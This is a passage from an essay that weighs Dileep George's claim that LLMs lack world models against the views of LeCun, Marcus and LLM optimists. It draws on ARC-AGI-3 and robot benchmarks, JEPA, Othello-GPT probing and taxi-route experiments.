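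The narrower claim from 2024 has held up better. Dedieu and colleagues wrote about ordinary transformers trained on next-token prediction, and Astra is much more than that. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, LLMs that could not reason at length before answering still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. Progress came once developers trained models to reason, using domains such as programming where software can check the answers. George was right that scaling up text prediction would not be enough, but he seems to have underestimated how far developers could get by building on it.

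Astra's world model is also partly outside the network's fixed parameters, in notes and reasoning that Astra writes and rereads. George's group also planned with an explicit graph outside the network, so he can fairly say that explicit models turned out to matter. But his group had to extract that graph, whereas Astra wrote its own model in symbols. If a transformer can write such a model whenever it needs one, the case for replacing the transformer is much weaker.

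A score cannot settle George's Simons claim that LLMs understand very differently from people, because two players can finish a level in the same number of moves for different reasons. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) more directly compares how people and LLMs form world models and correct their errors. It collects reports from people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3 and compares them with published LLM reasoning.

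### Robots and the cost of learning

George thinks text lacks everyday physical knowledge, and controlling robots is a good test of whether that gap holds LLMs back. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put LLMs in control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 test episodes. It also led the firm's test with physical robot arms, scoring 79 to Claude Fable 5.2's 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

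An LLM that had learned nothing useful about the physical world probably couldn't do this well after five practice runs. But the model tested failed 39 times in a simulator, and the result is still quite compatible with George's view that some things can be learned through a body and senses but not from text.

The test also bears on continual learning, another item on McCaleb's list. The model improves by keeping written notes, while its parameters stay the same. That may be enough for many jobs, but five practice runs can't show whether it could replace years of experience.

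These results bear least on the part of George's argument about data efficiency. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, so it learns a new game from very little experience. But the action count excludes what the model learned in training and the reasoning it does between moves. ARC Prize put the cost of the 99.9% run at about $19,000. With 55 games in the test set at launch, that is roughly $340 a game, for puzzles that people are meant to finish within about 20 minutes. People also bring years of experience and abilities shaped by evolution, which complicates the comparison. Still, nothing here suggests that an LLM could acquire its abilities from about as much language as a child hears.

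Astera's *Neuro-AI* page describes measuring progress on tasks where people do much better than the best AI, but that measure is getting harder to use. ARC-AGI-3 was such a task a month after George joined Astera, and by autumn it hardly was. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### AI as a source of new ideas

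George's project also depends on new ideas, and LLMs may supply some of them. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks AI showed in 2026 that it can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. The team's examples were OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

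Results like these lend some support to the objection that LLMs, unlike zeppelins, could help to design their replacements. If George is right that AGI needs a different architecture, LLMs could shorten the search for it, at Astera or at the companies that already have the most computing power. However, both mathematical problems were precisely stated, and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. The search for a new architecture is less well specified. A promising design may look worse than a transformer until someone has trained it at great scale, and researchers first have to decide which design is worth funding. George put that question to the neuroscientists in 2025.

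## George, LeCun, Marcus and the LLM optimists compared

Like George, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus say that LLMs lack a proper world model, but the three mean slightly different things by the term. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, has complained that the term is becoming a buzzword. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the startup World Labs, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms" in AI, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

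None of the four camps has committed to a decisive test, so the last column below lists results that would be hard to reconcile with each view.

| | What a world model is | Whether LLMs have one | What AI needs | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | A structure of hidden states and actions that a planner can search | Only a model of text, or at best an implicit one | Structured models based on how the brain learns | LLMs planning well in truly new situations |
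| LeCun | A predictor of what an action will do to the world | Not of the physical world | Abstract prediction learned from video and other sensor data | LLMs learning unfamiliar physical tasks quickly and cheaply |
| Marcus | A lasting record of things in the world, updated as they change | No robust one | Explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks | LLMs reliably obeying the rules they can recite |
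| LLM optimists | Whatever in the network represents the causes of its data | Yes, an imperfect one that is improving | Better training, more computation and tools | The same failures persisting in much stronger models |

### LeCun: predicting without words or pixels

In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. George's clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) fits this definition, on a very small scale.

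The hard part is deciding what to predict. An LLM gives a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, which works well for text. A video of a tree in the wind has no such list, and nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A system that has to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity trying to predict the leaves' movement.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of what comes next. Call the scene so far *x* and the scene that follows *y*. One encoder turns *x* into a list of numbers, *s<sub>x</sub>*, and another turns *y* into *s<sub>y</sub>*. A predictor then tries to work out *s<sub>y</sub>* from *s<sub>x</sub>* and, if the system is to plan, an action *a*. In a simple version, training minimizes the squared error

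$$\lVert s_y-\mathrm{Pred}(s_x,a)\rVert^2$$

The encoders are trained too, so they can learn to drop the leaves and keep the car driving past the tree. But they can also learn to output the same numbers for every scene, which makes the predictor always right and the description worthless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs goes into preventing it. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) describes a recent version that replaces a collection of engineering tricks with a constraint that the representations spread out evenly in every direction, which keeps them from all being the same.

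To plan, a JEPA can encode the current scene and the goal, run the predictor forward on many candidate sequences of actions, and pick the one that ends closest to the goal. Balestriero (2026) reported in *LeWAM* that training the representation, the predictor and the choice of actions together raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with long horizons. The method still fails more than half the time on long-horizon tasks, so it hasn't solved the problem that LeCun and George say LLMs can't solve.

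LeCun now pursues this approach at his company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs says it is developing models that ignore unpredictable details and predict in representation space, for uses such as robotics, healthcare and industrial control. It acknowledges that generative models have been "astonishingly successful" for language. The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says a saleable product is about five years away, and ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), summarizing a September TechCrunch article, singles out AMI for its secrecy. So the evidence for LeCun's approach comes mostly from research papers, including Meta's earlier work on V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from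 over a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data.

*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This supports LeCun's claim that LLMs are a wasteful way to learn about the world. It is weaker evidence that the small model could use its picture to do anything an LLM can't.

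LeCun's case against LLMs is partly about data. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In the interview *AI for the Real World*, he also says that LLMs can't really search for an answer, and that making them write out their reasoning is a "very, very inefficient" way to approach real reasoning. He defines intelligence almost as George does, as solving new problems one hasn't trained on. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are as much of a problem for his definition as for George's. His complaint about inefficiency has held up better than his claim that LLMs can't search.

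George and LeCun disagree about what the representation should look like. George's hidden states are separate nodes that a standard search algorithm can explore. A JEPA's states are points in a continuous space, and planning with them usually requires sampling actions and comparing the results. An encoder that sees only the current image will give two identical-looking rooms the same representation, which is the problem George built the CSCG to solve. JEPAs have the advantage of learning directly from raw video, whereas George's group had to sort images into categories before its models could use them.

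LeCun and George also use biology differently. LeCun takes children and animals as evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but thinks engineers may achieve it however they like. George thinks the details of how the cortex learns should narrow the choice of designs. His approach is likely to help if the brain's solution is one of very few that work, and could slow him down if many solutions work.

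### Marcus: symbols and rules

In a June 2025 essay on generative AI's failure to form robust models of the world, Marcus defined a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in some part of the world. Even ants have one, since they keep track of where they are as they wander. His best-known example of the failure is that LLMs make illegal chess moves, even though they have been trained on the rules and a huge number of games and can recite the rules on request. A conventional chess program doesn't make illegal moves, because it stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move.

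Marcus made a similar point about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of eight takes 255 moves, and a very short program can list them. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that systems that can't manage this won't "solve physics", and that he has no interest in an AGI that can't do arithmetic. He favors combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, so that a fact about a piece or a disk stays fixed until something changes it.

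These failures show that a model can state a rule without being able to apply it every time. They don't show that the model has no representation of the board, since people who understand chess also occasionally make illegal moves, especially when playing from memory. Marcus's examples also describe particular models at particular times. He told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns", which is hard to reconcile with the progress of 2026. His best reply is that much of this progress came from models that write code and explicit rules, and so have moved toward the hybrids he recommended.

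George is closer to Marcus than to LeCun in wanting explicit structure, and in 2020 he too expected AGI to combine neural networks with structured models and program learning. But in Marcus's standard example, the programmer already knows the representation's categories, such as pieces and squares, while George's CSCG has to learn its hidden states from experience. This makes the CSCG a better account of how an animal could learn a map, but it is much further from doing arithmetic or playing chess.

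### The optimists' case

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. He gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a model has to keep track of the characters, their motives and the clues, as well as knowing which words tend to follow which.

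The argument is sound for perfect prediction, but real models predict imperfectly and can often come close by using shortcuts. Optimists reply that people take shortcuts too. Scott Alexander wrote in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that people have world models only in the way they have utility functions, in that their messy patterns of thought approximate the formal ideal when they work well. If so, a model's ridiculous mistakes show that its approximation is poor, and more training might improve it.

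The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model is Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "A4," and learned to predict the next one without any information about the rules or the existence of a board.

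Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered its activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

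A linear probe had failed, with an error rate above 20%, which suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white, as the first researchers had done. The network represented the board from the point of view of whoever was about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

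This refutes the strong claim that training on sequences can only produce statistics about sequences. It also makes illegal chess moves look more like a failure of a particular model than a limit of next-token prediction. But Othello-GPT learned a tiny world from millions of games, and the moves in a game transcript completely determine the position. An experiment on Othello therefore can't test George's 2020 complaint that text leaves out much of what people know about the world.

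### Directions without a map

The share of legal moves can also be a misleading measure of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this with a version of Connect 4 in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces deep, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

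For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest." They trained one model on the shortest routes and another on random walks. On new pairs of locations, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

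Vafa and colleagues then tested whether each model had a coherent map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. The shortest-route model scored only 0.10 out of 1, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and got streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

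They also introduced detours, by sometimes replacing the model's chosen move with a random legal one. These are the shares of routes that remained valid:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The routes in the first model's training data averaged about 40 moves, so at a 1% chance per move most similar routes would have no detour. The drop to 69% suggests that a single detour was often enough to get the model lost. This is the closed-road example from the start of George's argument, and the model that gave the best directions failed it. The random-walk model did very well, although it used the same kind of network and the same next-token training. The failure evidently depended a great deal on the data, since training only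 on efficient routes does little to teach a model what lies off them.

Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on recognizing that two different sets of clues left the same seating possible. These results are better evidence about LLMs than the taxi models are, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

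### Inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside the random-walk model after all. They could identify the taxi's location from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and then gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection usually grew the most. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this information, the taxi still made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

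The model made errors because it misrepresented its location. It represented more than 4,500 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlapped. When a ride was already long but still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for the true location weakened and another intersection's pattern could become stronger. The model then chose moves that were legal at that other intersection. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout each ride. On test rides to destinations much farther away than in training, the share without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the hardest detour test, success rose from 63% to 72%, so misrepresenting the location explains only some of the failures there.

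But Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from the shortest-route model's activity. So Vafa and colleagues were right that a model with a poor map can give near-perfect directions, but wrong to infer from the random-walk model's strange routes that its map was incoherent.

In George's strongest experiment, Dedieu and colleagues trained their ordinary transformer on random walks, the kind of data that gave the taxi model an accurate map. That transformer may well have learned a map too, in a form their planner couldn't use.

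A change in training may narrow the gap further. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller taxi models, one of which was also trained to predict its own next internal state. A probe recovered the correct next intersection 95% of the time in that model, compared with 82% in the ordinary one. LeCun's JEPA also predicts internal representations, and George's group had improved its maps by training a transformer to predict its next code. All three approaches train a model to predict what state comes next, and a transformer can be trained this way.

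### What remains once the meaning is fixed

If a world model is any internal representation of an environment that a network uses to make predictions, transformers can have one, and Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model do. If it has to be an explicit structure that another program can search, an ordinary transformer doesn't supply one, though a current LLM can write one in rules or code. Marcus also requires the representation to be stable, and the taxi model's representation of its location was not. In much of the public argument, one side shows that LLMs meet the first definition and the other shows that they fail a stricter one.

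The remaining disagreement is about how reliable and general these models can become. A model may have a good map of its training environment and still get its location wrong in unusual conditions, which are the ones George cares about. Optimists expect broader training to fix this, and the random-walk result supports them. George and LeCun expect unusual cases to keep arising faster than training can cover them.

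To plan with a written model, an LLM has to record the state of the world after each imagined action, so the state must be compact enough to write down. This is easy for a puzzle or a chessboard, though early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 still struggled to do it for more than a few steps. Models in 2026 do it much better. The state of a crumpled shirt, or of a hand closing around a coffee cup, is far harder to write down because small differences in shape and pressure affect what happens next. If LLMs stall, it is more likely to be on physical tasks like these than in games or mathematics. LeCun's approach targets this problem more directly than George's published models do.

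George, LeCun and Marcus could all accept that an LLM can eventually learn a given environment and still argue that it needs far too much data or computation to do so. Researchers could test this claim by giving an LLM and a rival system the same few attempts at an unfamiliar task, then changing the task and measuring all the data and computation each system used, including in its earlier training. AMI and Astera would need to win such comparisons on tasks that matter, because an LLM that works will be hard to displace even if it is inefficient.
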